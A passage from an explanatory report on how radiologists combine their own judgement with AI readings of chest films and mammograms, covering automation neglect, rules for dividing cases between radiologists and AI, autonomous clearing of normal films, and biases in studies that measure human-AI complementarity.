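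With these weights, automation neglect almost disappears. The radiologist in the example would go from 20 to 55 percent, which is even further in the wrong direction if the correct answer is 17 percent. The evidence for double counting is therefore fairly strong, but the claim that radiologists undervalue the AI relative to themselves depends on how their probability estimates are treated.

### Why this differs from the experiments on missed cancers

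Bernstein's and Taib's experiments seem to show the reverse, because radiologists who would have found a cancer alone often missed it when the AI had missed it. Part of the conflict comes from what the experiments measured. Take the AI from the earlier example, with a sensitivity and specificity of 90 percent. When it marks nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 40 percent chance of cancer and the AI marks nothing. With a weight of 0.26 on the AI's result and 0.88 on the radiologist's own estimate, the probability falls to 28 percent.

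In Agarwal's experiment, the typical radiologist acted as though a false alarm was half as bad as a miss, which means asking for follow-up when the probability is above about 33 percent. When the AI's reading lowers the radiologist's estimate from 40 to 28 percent, the patient no longer gets a CT scan, and if the patient has cancer, the AI has led the radiologist to miss it. Yet this radiologist gave the AI's failure to flag anything only a quarter of its full weight. If the two opinions were independent, the correct probability would be 7 percent, so a radiologist who combined them perfectly would also have missed the cancer.

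An experiment that counts only the cases where the AI was wrong measures how often a wrong output changes the radiologist's answer, so it will find harm even among radiologists who trust the AI too little. To find out whether radiologists give the AI too much weight overall, researchers also need cases where it was right, with right and wrong cases in realistic proportions. Taib's experiment contained far more AI errors than a clinic would, and Bernstein's used invented AI results, whereas the radiologists in Agarwal's saw the unaltered output of a real AI.

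However, the weights do not fully explain why radiologists miss cancers after a wrong AI result. Radiologists in Bernstein's experiment missed almost none of the four cancers when they read without AI, so they were probably quite sure of most of them. With the same weights, a radiologist who was 80 percent sure of a cancer would drop only to 66 percent and would still ask for a CT scan. Yet Bernstein's radiologists missed far more of these cancers when the AI was wrong.

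The display may account for some of this, because radiologists may give more weight to a flat "normal" than to a probability of 12 percent. The AI may also have changed how they looked at the film. The log-odds model takes the radiologist's own opinion as given and estimates how the AI's evidence shifts it, but a radiologist who stops searching because the AI has marked nothing never forms the opinion they would have formed alone. Radiologists could therefore show automation neglect when they have already seen an opacity, yet trust the AI too much when they haven't yet found a nodule.

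### Differences between radiologists

In Agarwal's experiment, radiologists differed in how they weighed the AI's opinion against their own, even after the researchers adjusted for sampling error. This is better evidence of real differences between radiologists than the fact that 48 percent did better with the AI than without it, because about half would appear to improve by chance even if the AI had no effect on anyone.

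In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) used data on 140 radiologists and 15 chest-film tasks to look for characteristics that predict who benefits from AI assistance. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who gained. Agarwal and colleagues, whose experiment supplied the data, report that unaided accuracy did not either.

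These results may be consistent with the experiments in which experienced readers were better at resisting wrong advice, because a reader who resists wrong advice may also resist correct advice, and the overall gain depends on both. The results give little support for offering AI only to a hospital's junior radiologists on the theory that the senior ones don't need it.

Knowing how good one's own readings are does seem to matter. Agarwal and colleagues cite *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), by Daniel Martin, for the finding that radiologists with better-calibrated beliefs about their own accuracy gained more from the AI. This makes sense, since such radiologists can better judge when to defer. But this is only a correlation and doesn't establish that teaching radiologists about their own accuracy would improve their use of AI.

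In everyday practice, radiologists differ widely in how readily they accept AI output. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) covers more than 100,000 scans and nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system, when the hospitals introduced software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. This is a different task from reading chest films. Some radiologists rejected half of the clots the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. Women were 6 percentage points less likely than men to override the AI.

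### Objections to the experiment

The most obvious objection to the experiment is that its software was already several years old when Agarwal and colleagues first circulated their paper in 2023. A current AI reader would probably be more accurate and less often uncertain. Since the harm occurred mostly on films where the AI's readings were uncertain, radiologists might do better with a newer one. But the more accurate an AI is, the more a radiologist loses by giving its reading a quarter of its proper weight. The experiment is a better guide to how people combine two opinions than to how much a hospital would gain from an AI sold in late 2026.

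The two main findings are also broad, and neither requires looking for something small like a nodule. When the researchers pooled all the findings for which the AI gave a probability, they again found no average gain. The estimated weights were similar to those for the two main findings, at 0.26 for the AI and 1.07 for the radiologist.

A more serious limitation is how little time the radiologists spent with this AI. Before starting, they read about its performance, looked at 50 example films with its output and had to pass a short quiz. About 60 percent had used some AI tool for radiology before. The Vietnamese radiologists had the most practice, with 120 AI-assisted readings over four sessions. The AI was no more helpful to them in the last session than in the first, which is some evidence that radiologists don't quickly learn to use it better, but 120 readings are only a few days' work.

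Over a longer period, radiologists do change how they respond. In Goldsmith-Pinkham's data, they initially rejected 30 percent of the clots the AI flagged, but only 12 percent by the second year. If the new radiologists were showing automation neglect, the drop could mean they were overcoming it. It could also reflect growing automation bias, or radiologists tiring of disagreement. The study has no independent verdict on each scan, so it does not show whether the readings became more accurate. Patient mortality did not change.

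Some of the overrides look mistaken. After radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot in 54 percent of the follow-up scans done within 30 days. But treatment can dissolve a clot in that time, and patients who have a second scan differ from those who don't.

Other objections concern how the radiologists gave their answers. In practice, radiologists write reports and rarely state a probability, and one who moves a slider from 20 to 32 percent might have written the same sentence at both settings. To check this, Agarwal and colleagues sorted the slider positions into six verbal categories, from "highly unlikely" to "highly likely", and found the same pattern of gains and losses. The yes-or-no decisions about follow-up also got worse when the AI was unsure.

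The radiologists showed little sign of trying less hard than usual, even though their readings did not affect anyone's care. They were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally reported the films at Stanford, and offering some of them a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

The choice of patients may matter more, because none of them had an earlier chest film, and access to earlier films is one of the main advantages radiologists can have over an AI. With those films, the radiologists might have had better reasons to overrule the AI, and the ideal combination of radiologist and AI might have outperformed the AI alone by more, but they would not have learned when to defer to it from the films alone.

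Despite these limits, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should usually assign a film either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it.

### Chest-film studies that found gains

Other studies have found that AI does help people read chest films. AuntMinnie's *AI improves chest x-ray interpretation in real-world study* describes one by Kalra and colleagues, in which six readers reported films with and without the commercial product Insight CXR. Two were fully qualified attending radiologists, two were fellows specialising in the chest, and two were residents. They wrote their findings into a template designed to resemble normal reporting, which avoids one objection to the slider. But with only two readers at each level, the result depends heavily on which individuals took part.

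Doctors who are not radiologists may have more to gain. AuntMinnie's *AI lifts nonradiologists' x-ray interpretation skill levels* reports on Chest-CAD, software that marks suspicious regions and assigns each to one of eight categories. The researchers tested the software alone on 20,000 films and compared radiologists and other physicians with and without its help. An emergency doctor who has seen far fewer films than a radiologist brings less information that the AI might duplicate, so there is less to count twice. If the AI reads films much better than the doctor, the doctor can improve considerably even while giving it less weight than it deserves.

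Marking findings on the film may also help. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment got only a number. If the AI gave a 45 percent probability of an opacity, they could not tell whether it was based on the patch they had already noticed or on something they had missed, so they could not tell whether the number was new evidence. A mark would show them which it was, at least for findings that have a specific location, but Agarwal and colleagues did not test this.

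On 30 November 2026, Aidoc released results from more than 20,000 chest films and CT scans for the report-drafting software First Read. According to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), specialists reviewed the reports without knowing which ones had started from an AI draft. They found discrepancies likely to matter to the patient in 3.3 percent of chest-film reports written with First Read and 4.8 percent of those written without it. For CT, the figures were 2.4 and 4.4 percent.

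On chest films, this amounts to 15 fewer important discrepancies per 1,000 reports, which would be a substantial benefit. It also concerns a much newer kind of AI than CheXpert. Aidoc (2026) describes First Read as an extension of its foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The software is still investigational. Its FDA breakthrough designation covers four life-threatening findings, according to Imaging Technology News (2026), although the draft reports describe many more.

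Aidoc, which makes the software, sponsored the study and calls the results preliminary. If radiologists could choose when to use First Read, they may have used it on easier films, which would account for some of the difference. The study also relies on the reviewers' judgement, so a faint nodule that both the radiologist and the reviewer overlook does not count as a discrepancy. Blinding the reviewers was a strength, however, because it makes favouritism towards the AI an unlikely explanation.

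Aidoc's announcement compares reports written with and without First Read, but doesn't describe a test of the AI alone. The results are therefore evidence that First Read helped radiologists, but not that radiologists using it do better than the AI alone. To test that, Aidoc could have also given the reviewers some unedited AI drafts, without telling them which ones were unedited. If 6 percent of those drafts had contained an important discrepancy, the radiologists would have been correcting the AI's mistakes as well as benefiting from its help. If only 2 percent had, their edits would have been making the reports worse.

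## Dividing the films between radiologist and AI

Delegation is a rule that sends each case to the AI, the radiologist, or both. In most of the experiments described so far, the radiologist judged every film with the AI's opinion on the screen, so the pair did well only if the radiologist knew when to overrule the AI. A hospital that delegates makes part of that decision in advance. When a film goes to the AI alone, a radiologist can neither overturn a correct reading nor catch a mistake.

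### How a divided workload can beat both readers

A hospital can achieve complementarity over its whole workload even if its radiologists never see the AI's opinion of a film. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI gives confident scores to 6,000 of 10,000 films and uncertain scores to the other 4,000, and that the radiologists and the AI would make the following errors.

| Films | Errors if the AI decides | Errors if the radiologist decides |
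|---|---|---|
| 6,000 with a confident AI score | 60 | 180 |
| 4,000 with an uncertain AI score | 800 | 480 |
| All 10,000 | 860 | 660 |

If the AI decides the first group and the radiologist decides the second, they make 60 + 480 = 540 errors, fewer than either would make alone. Dividing the films reduces errors only if each reader is better on some group of films and the hospital can identify those groups before a radiologist opens the films. The AI's score is the obvious way to sort them, since the software already produces it.

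Delegation wastes information. The radiologist might know about an old film that would have changed the answer on one of the 6,000, and an ideal reader could learn something about the 4,000 from even an uncertain AI score. But delegation spares radiologists from having to judge how much an AI's opinion should change their own, which they did badly in the Stanford experiment.

### The best rule for the Stanford films

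Agarwal and colleagues used results from 227 radiologists to work out the best rule for dividing films when looking for airspace opacity. For each level of the AI's probability, they estimated the cost of errors if the AI decided alone, a radiologist decided alone, or a radiologist decided after seeing the AI's output. They then added $10 per patient for the radiologist's time, with or without the AI, which is roughly what they had paid, and nothing for the AI's reading.

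The best way to divide the films depends on the dollar cost of missing an opacity, which nobody knows, so the researchers tried a wide range of values. Below $100, the AI decides almost every case, because a radiologist's time costs more than the errors it prevents. As the cost of a miss rises, radiologists take on more cases, but never more than 51 percent, and they read most of those without seeing the AI's output. The most accurate rule saves $4.90 of the $10 reading cost, and its errors still cost less than those of radiologists who read every case.

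Joint reading by a radiologist and the AI was seldom better than both the radiologist alone and the AI alone. On films the AI rated below 20 percent, its advice helped radiologists, but the AI did better still by itself. When the AI was unsure, radiologists did best without it. If radiologists combined the AI's opinion with their own perfectly, the best rule would assign many more cases to joint reading. Even then, if a miss costs $10,000, the AI would decide 21 percent of cases alone, because the radiologist's reading would not change the decision.

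A real department would probably save less than this, because the rule handles one finding at a time. A film that the AI can safely read for opacity may still need a radiologist to look for a nodule. If the AI could take half of the films for each of two unrelated findings, only a quarter would need no radiologist. Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the rule from radiologists who read an ordinary mix of films, and radiologists may read differently once they know that the AI has handled the easy ones.

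### A rule tested on new cases

In a follow-up paper, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested such rules in fact-checking instead of radiology. Members of the American public judged whether statements from Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and in some conditions they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that the statement was true. GPT-4o was a leading language model in 2024, when the experiment took place. The researchers first used 1,501 people to find where the AI did better than people who could see its estimate. They then designed their rules from the results and tested them on a new group.

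| Who decides | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without AI | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who see its estimate | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements between people and the AI worked better than relying on either alone. Showing people the AI's estimate on the statements left to them added only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. A formula that combined each person's answer with the AI's estimate on every statement reached 75.3 percent, so the simple division had already achieved nearly all of the possible gain.

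The volunteers made a different mistake from the radiologists. They gave the AI's estimate nearly the right weight but greatly overrated their own judgement. Dividing the cases still helped, which is some evidence that the benefit doesn't depend on exactly how people misuse the AI. The researchers also helped the volunteers who worked without the AI by telling them that 57 percent of the statements left to them were true, compared with about 65 percent of all the statements. A hospital could likewise tell radiologists how common cancer is among the films that the AI passes on.

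The benefit of dividing the work shrinks as the AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, which judged 86.4 percent of the statements correctly with web access. The best rule would send people 13.9 percent of the statements, down from 45.5 percent with GPT-4o, and would beat the AI alone by only 0.4 percentage points. If people decided everything after seeing Sol's estimates, accuracy would fall to 83 percent. These predictions assume people would respond to Sol's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's. Radiologists may remain useful for longer than these volunteers because they are experts and may have old films and a patient's history that the AI lacks.

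### AI that clears normal films

The form of delegation closest to use on chest films has the AI report the films it classifies as clearly normal while radiologists read the rest. Its appeal is that it could save radiologists time. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, cites a study in which AI assistance saved radiologists 1.5 seconds per chest film, or 7.8 hours over 18,680 films. If the AI had instead reported 40 percent of those films on its own, and a radiologist would have spent the 34 seconds mentioned earlier on each, it would have saved about 71 hours.

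Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies of this arrangement in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*. Here are five of the studies.

| Source of the films | Films | Share the AI cleared | Abnormal films it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals | 1,529 | 8.5% | 10 of 1,100 (0.9%) |
| South Korean health checks | 5,887 | 42.9% | 18 of 650 (2.8%) |
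| Dutch hospitals | 1,670 | 53.0% | 18 of 225 (8.0%) |
| Visa checks in the United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 749 of 19,632 (3.8%) |
| Several sites in India | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 1,011 of 3,033 (33.3%) |

The reviewers had to reconstruct most of these counts from published accuracy figures. They list the Danish share as 28 percent, but that is the share of normal films. RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays* gives 7.8 percent as the share of all films that AI could have correctly reported by itself. A hospital full of sick patients has few normal films to clear, so results from visa checks are a poor guide to how much work AI would save there.

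Vasilev and colleagues calculate a pooled sensitivity of 97.8 percent and conclude, too confidently, that these systems are ready for clinical practice. The studies they pooled include a Russian one, also led by Vasilev, that reports no false alarms among 575,549 films from preventive examinations. If that is right, 45 percent of those films were abnormal, while their review gives the usual range as 1 to 20 percent. The study may have counted every film that the AI passed on as abnormal, which would inflate its sensitivity of 99.9 percent. The AI missed 290 abnormal films, so if the true prevalence was between 1 and 20 percent, its sensitivity was between 95 and 99.7 percent. The more useful figure is the share of cleared films that were abnormal, which was about one in 1,100.

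A count of misses also doesn't show how serious they are. In a second Danish study, published in 2024, researchers set an AI reader to three levels of sensitivity. At 99.9 percent it cleared 24.5 percent of the unremarkable films, at 99 percent it cleared 47.1 percent, and at 98 percent it cleared 52.7 percent, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?*. The radiologists' reports had a sensitivity of 87.2 percent. But when the researchers lowered the AI's sensitivity to match, the AI made critical misses on 2.2 percent of the abnormal films and the radiologists on 1.1 percent, HCPLive reports. Louis Plesner, who led the study, thinks the radiologists made fewer critical misses because they took the patient's situation into account. He concludes that an AI reader has to be more sensitive than a radiologist before it reports normal films alone. The AI was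 more sensitive at all three original settings, and the figures suggest that at 98 or 99 percent a hospital could still clear about half of its unremarkable films.

Hospitals also need to agree on what "normal" means. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, point out that studies define it differently and that some count minor or long-standing changes as unremarkable. A looser definition lets the AI clear more films. A correct report of a normal film can still mislead if it doesn't address why the patient came. For example, a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may still need a CT scan.

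The law differs between countries. According to Nash and colleagues, British radiation rules require a human operator to sign the final report, so hospitals cannot legally let AI report films alone. They also cite a survey in which 80 percent of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5 percent endorsed autonomous AI. In the European Union, Oxipit obtained the first product certificate for autonomous analysis of chest films, and the imaging company Sectra (2026) completed its purchase of Oxipit in April. Companies can therefore sell such software there, subject to national rules on who is responsible for a report. In the United States, a radiologist still gives final approval to the reports that First Read drafts, according to Hall (2026).

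*Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences* describes a compromise tried at a clinic in Singapore. Under a programme that began in January 2025, the family doctor may act on a film that the AI classifies as normal before a radiologist has reported it. The radiologist's report follows by the next day. This saves time for the patient, though not for the radiologist, who can still catch the AI's mistakes.

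### What clearing 4,000 films does to the other 6,000

In the earlier example of 10,000 chest films with 100 cancers, suppose the AI clears 4,000 films, including two with cancer. The remaining 6,000 films contain 98 cancers, so prevalence rises from 1 percent to 1.6 percent. The radiologist then sees a cancer every 61 films on average, instead of every 100.

The hospital will not necessarily find more cancers. If the radiologist still detects 80 percent of the cancers they see, they find 78 of the 98, compared with 80 when reading everything. To make up the difference, they must detect about 82 percent of the 98. A radiologist who spends some of the saved time reading more slowly might well reach that rate, but the change in prevalence alone is unlikely to raise detection much. Evans's breast radiologists missed far fewer cancers in the laboratory than in the clinic, but prevalence in the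 laboratory was 50 percent, compared with 1.6 percent among the films the radiologist reads here.

False alarms should fall too, since nobody raises one on a film the AI has cleared. If the radiologist's 495 false alarms were spread evenly over the cancer-free films, clearing films this way would remove about 200 of them. It will probably remove fewer, because the AI clears the films a radiologist is least likely to find suspicious.

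Leaving the cleared films to the AI spares radiologists the impossible task of monitoring them, but it also means nobody can catch the AI's misses. A patient whose disease the AI missed goes home with a normal report, and the hospital learns of the mistake only if the patient comes back.

Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists report a random sample of the films that the AI calls normal. This would show whether the AI had started to fail badly, but it is a poor way to find rare misses. A sample of 200 from the 4,000 has only about a 10 percent chance of including either cancer. Staying vigilant would also be harder than with the unmarked films in the earlier example, because cancer is rarer in the sample. Searching later medical records for patients diagnosed with lung cancer after a cleared film would find more of the misses, but months late.

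The maker can detect some changes sooner. Vara's software for clearing normal mammograms comes with a system that sets the threshold for each clinic and tracks daily performance and changes in equipment, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. The system addresses the kind of fault that followed the software update in Scotland, but it cannot identify an individual missed cancer.

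The effect on radiologists' skill depends on how many normal films they still read. Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, found that radiologists at a Dutch general hospital had reported 69.5 percent of chest films as normal. If the AI took 4,000 normal films out of every 10,000, the normal share of the radiologists' work would fall to about 49 percent. Many normal films would remain, but they would be the odd-looking ones that the AI did not clear. Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists could lose confidence in calling a film normal, and that trainees would see too few ordinary chests to learn from. They suggest returning some cleared films to the worklist at random and giving trainees collections of normal films. Both seem easy to do, though each returned film adds back some of the work the AI had saved.

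Dividing the films would make an AI outage harder to handle than it would be in a department where the AI only marks films. A hospital that had cut its staffing to match 6,000 films would suddenly have 10,000 to read, and its radiologists would not have read the easy ones recently. This is close to the takeover that Bainbridge described, although the radiologists would not have to read the films immediately.

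### Sorting mammograms by risk

The largest randomised test of sorting cases by AI risk score is the Swedish MASAI trial in breast screening, which assigned more than 105,000 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI system scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, so every mammogram was still read by at least one radiologist.

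Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that the AI group needed 44 percent fewer readings. Radiologists found 338 cancers in that group and 262 in the control group, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. The extra cancers could have been harmless, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which are found between screenings. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2026 that there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The difference could be due to chance, but the result is good evidence that halving the readings for most women did not cause more cancers to be missed. Specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups.

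This is much stronger evidence than any study of AI clearing chest films, but it supports a milder arrangement. The radiologists also saw the AI's scores and, on the riskier mammograms, its marks. Sorting the mammograms by risk explains the saving in work, but the marks may have helped more than the sorting in finding the extra cancers. Chest films usually get only one reading, so a hospital that copied MASAI would have no second reading to remove. It would have to add one for the riskiest films, which might find more cancers but would take more time.

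The trial does not solve the vigilance problem. A radiologist reading a mammogram that the AI rated low-risk knows the rating and has no colleague to catch a miss. The overall results suggest that any loss of attention was small compared with the benefits, at least during the trial.

Researchers in Norway have simulated a bolder rule for breast tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, in which radiologists read only the examinations that the AI rates as high-risk. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, Yao and Chae (2026) report that this could cut human reading by about 70 percent while missing 2.7 percent of the cancers found at screening. The simulation used 30,724 past examinations, so it cannot show how radiologists would behave if they read only high-risk cases.

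### AI as a check on the radiologist

A hospital can also reverse the order, so that the radiologist reads and reports every film and the AI then looks for anything the report left out. This adds work but can find cancers that the radiologist missed. Having the AI clear normal films first saves time, but it can help radiologists find more cancers only by letting them read better.

Topff and colleagues ran such a check on 25,104 chest films from two Dutch hospitals. One program looked for findings on the film, and another extracted the findings from the radiologist's written report. The two sets of findings differed on 5,289 films, or 21.1 percent. A radiologist employed by the software's maker reviewed these in less than five hours and picked out 47 with an important missed finding. The hospitals' radiologists confirmed missed findings on 35 of them: 25 lung nodules, six small pneumothoraces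 and four consolidations.

That is one confirmed miss for every 151 films flagged. Reviewing the flags is therefore much like watching a system that seldom fails, and a reviewer who spends about three seconds on each film may overlook some of the misses that the AI correctly found. Many of the flags came from wrong AI findings or from reports with vague phrases such as "known extensive disease", so better software could make the job less tedious. The yield also varies widely. Topff and colleagues cite two earlier studies of films reported as normal, in which AI helped find relevant misses on 2.4 and 11.3 percent of the films.

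Otherwise, this arrangement avoids most of Bainbridge's ironies, as do others in which radiologists read first. If the software stops working, the radiologists carry on as before. They might search less carefully if they knew that a machine would check their work, but Topff's study can't show whether this happens, because the AI examined films that radiologists had reported long before. Researchers in France have studied a similar check on mammograms that radiologists had classified as normal or benign.

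A much larger project used AI alongside routine reading at 41 hospitals in Poland, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Romania. Cipriano (2026) reported the results in *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection*. AI software analysed 494,688 chest films taken for any reason. Radiologists reviewed the images, and an external panel re-examined those the AI had flagged. The hospitals followed up 4,288 examinations and found 209 previously undiagnosed cancers, about one for every 2,400 films. Of the 189 patients with usable data, 45.5 percent were outside the Czech lung screening programme's age range of 55 to 75.

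"Previously undiagnosed" means that nobody knew of these 209 cancers before the film. A radiologist working without AI would have found some of them, perhaps most, on the same film. Daniel Kvak, who presented the results and is chief technology officer of the software company Carebot, also argued that the project finds cancer earlier, because 44.1 percent of the newly diagnosed lung cancers were at stages I to III, compared with 29.3 percent of those already known or treated. But patients who already have a diagnosis have often had the disease for longer, so this difference would probably exist without AI. The results don't show how many of the 209 patients had a film on which the radiologist had reported nothing suspicious before seeing the AI's result, and that number is needed to judge what the AI added.

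## How to measure complementarity fairly

The cancer project in four Central and Eastern European countries did not show what the radiologists would have found without the AI. Many studies of assisted reading have a similar gap, which usually biases the result towards the AI, the radiologist or the pair.

### No test of the AI alone

Omitting the AI's performance alone from a comparison favours the clinician-AI pair, because a gain from assistance is then easy to mistake for complementarity. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, counted 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI. Only 36 also reported how the AI performed alone.

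Leaving out the AI's score on its own can reverse the conclusion. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 2,568 chest films in which AI raised the radiologists' AUC from 0.71 to 0.81, a large gain but still below the 0.96 that the AI scored alone.

Zhao and colleagues argue that comparing AI alone with clinicians has limited clinical use, and that researchers have therefore moved to multi-reader multi-case studies, in which several radiologists read the same cases with and without AI. This is reasonable where a radiologist has to sign every report. But the software must read the films for these studies anyway, so reporting its own score as well takes almost no extra work.

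### When the better score is partly luck

Comparing the pair with whichever party did better creates a smaller bias, this time against the pair. Suppose radiologists and the AI both truly find 80 percent of cancers, and a study estimates each figure with a standard error of 3 points, which takes about 178 cancers. Chance will push one estimate above the other. If the two errors are independent, the higher estimate averages

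80 + 3/√π ≈ 81.7 percent.

A pair that truly finds 81 percent of cancers beats both parties, but on average it will appear to lose by 0.7 points to the better of their two measured scores. When both parties read the same films, chance affects their scores in similar ways, so the better score is lower on average, at 81.2 percent if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. If one party is really five points better than the other, the bias shrinks to about a quarter of a point, because the same party usually scores higher. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues has this bias because it used the better of two measured scores.

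A human-AI pair that beats an inflated benchmark provides good evidence of complementarity. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), an experiment on restocking goods, people working with a language model scored 0.534 on average. The better of the two benchmarks, people alone and the model alone, scored 0.484. The gap was far too large to attribute to chance, even though the benchmark was probably a little too high.

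Drug regulators face the same question when a company combines two drugs in one product. The FDA requires evidence that the combination works better than each drug alone. Saha, Brannath and Bornkamp (2019), in *Testing multiple dose combinations in clinical trials*, describe a "min-test", which compares the combination with each drug and uses the weaker of the two results. A radiology study could likewise report two differences, the pair minus the radiologist and the pair minus the AI. Neither estimate is biased by using the same data to choose the better of the radiologist and the AI. The test is still strict. If the pair, the radiologist and the AI are all equally good and the three estimates are independent, a min-test with a nominal error rate of 5 percent falsely indicates complementarity only about 1 percent of the time.

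### Unequal information

Withholding the patient's history or earlier films from radiologists favours the AI, because radiologists normally have this information and the AI usually doesn't. It also makes the radiologist and AI together perform worse relative to the AI alone, since the radiologist has less to add. Withholding earlier films from an AI that could use them has the opposite effect on both comparisons.

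A third mistake is to compare radiologists who have both the AI and the patient's history with radiologists who have neither, which credits the AI with whatever the history contributed. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this by varying the two independently. The simplest fair rule is to give the radiologists and the AI the information they would normally have at the hospital the test is meant to inform. If that hospital's AI has no access to old films, the test should not give it any.

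### Thresholds and averages

Comparing sensitivity alone favours whichever side has the laxer threshold. Most researchers know this and report specificity too, but many then average each measure across radiologists. This favours the AI when some radiologists are stricter than others, even if they are all equally good at telling cancer from harmless shadows.

| Reader | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | d′ |
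|---|---|---|---|
| Strict radiologist | 60% | 1.3% | 2.49 |
| Lax radiologist | 95% | 20% | 2.49 |
| Average of the two | 77.5% | 10.6% | 2.00 |
| AI reader | 90% | 10% | 2.56 |

The AI is only slightly better than either radiologist, but it looks far better than their average because the average is worse than both. At a false-alarm rate of 10.6 percent, either radiologist would find 89 percent of the cancers.

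Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020) cite a review in *Docs are ROCs* that found readers' average sensitivity and specificity, or measures derived from them, in at least 70 percent of publications comparing people with AI. They recommend fitting one curve through all the readers' results instead, as researchers already do when they combine studies of a diagnostic test. In a well-known study of skin cancer, the average dermatologist fell below the AI's curve. A curve fitted through all the dermatologists' results had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.97, compared with 0.94 for the AI.

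Oakden-Rayner and Palmer also reanalysed CheXNet, an early pneumonia detector for chest films that its developers had described as significantly better than radiologists. Here the average was close to the fitted curve, but the sample was small, with four radiologists and about 60 cases of pneumonia. The radiologists' AUC was 0.73, with a confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.83, and the AI's was 0.77. These figures are approximate because they read most of the original results off published graphs, but an interval that wide does not support a claim of superiority.

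### Who decides what is correct

A reference standard made by human readers favours human readers. If the panel misses a faint nodule, the AI's correct report of it counts as a false alarm, and a radiologist who also misses it is scored as correct. The advantage is greatest for radiologists who had the same information as the panel. If the panel saw the AI's output, however, the standard favours the AI and anyone who followed it.

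*The LEADING guideline*, which sets standards for reporting how expert panels reach a diagnosis, finds that no established guideline fully covers such reporting. A study should at least state what the panel saw, whether its members judged alone or together, and how they settled disagreements.

A later diagnosis of cancer is a more independent standard if somebody looks for cancer in every patient. Suppose the AI finds 90 of 100 cancers, the radiologist finds 80, and both miss the same seven. If only patients with a suspicious reading get a CT scan, those seven are never found. The AI's sensitivity then appears to be 97 percent and the radiologist's 86 percent, and a pair that reports whatever either one flags appears to find every cancer.

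Following all patients for long enough mostly solves this. *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening*, a study of chest CT, counted a patient as positive if cancer turned up within two years. With chest films, however, some of those cancers were invisible or not yet present when the patient had the film. They lower everyone's sensitivity and do little to show who reads better. A panel can compare the film with the later CT to separate the visible tumours from the rest, and a study can report both counts.

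### Too much disease and too many AI errors

At a prevalence of 1 percent, a radiologist has to read 10,000 films to see 100 cancers, so researchers usually build test sets with a higher share of cancers. This probably favours the unaided radiologist, who tends to miss fewer cancers when they are common, as Evans found when comparing the breast clinic with the laboratory. The AI then improves the radiologist's reading less than it would in a hospital.

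Filling the set with AI errors has a larger effect. Suppose a test set contains 200 cancers, of which the AI missed 100. With the AI's marks on the screen, radiologists catch 30 of the 100 misses and wrongly dismiss 5 of the 100 cancers the AI found. The pair finds 125 cancers, or 62.5 percent, and the AI alone finds 50 percent, which looks like strong complementarity. But in ordinary work this AI finds 90 percent of cancers. At that rate, the pair finds

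0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 30 = 88.5 percent,

and does worse than the AI alone. The same kind of test set makes AI look harmful when the comparison is with unaided radiologists, as in Taib's experiment.

Researchers can correct the arithmetic by separately reporting how often radiologists catch the AI's errors and how often they wrongly override its correct readings, then weighting these rates by how often the AI is wrong and right in practice. This weighting can't correct for how a high AI error rate changes radiologists' behaviour.

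The alternative is to study ordinary work, which takes a great many films. To estimate a catch rate of about 30 percent to within 10 points either way, a study needs

n = 1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.1² ≈ 81 AI misses.

At one miss per 1,000 films, the study would need 81,000 films. If the AI found 99 percent of cancers, it would miss one per 10,000 films, and the study would need 810,000. The better the AI is, the more films it takes to find out whether radiologists are checking it properly.

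### Readers who are new to the AI, and readers who are used to it

It is hard to say whom inexperienced readers favour, because with practice they may either learn the product's weaknesses or stop checking it carefully.

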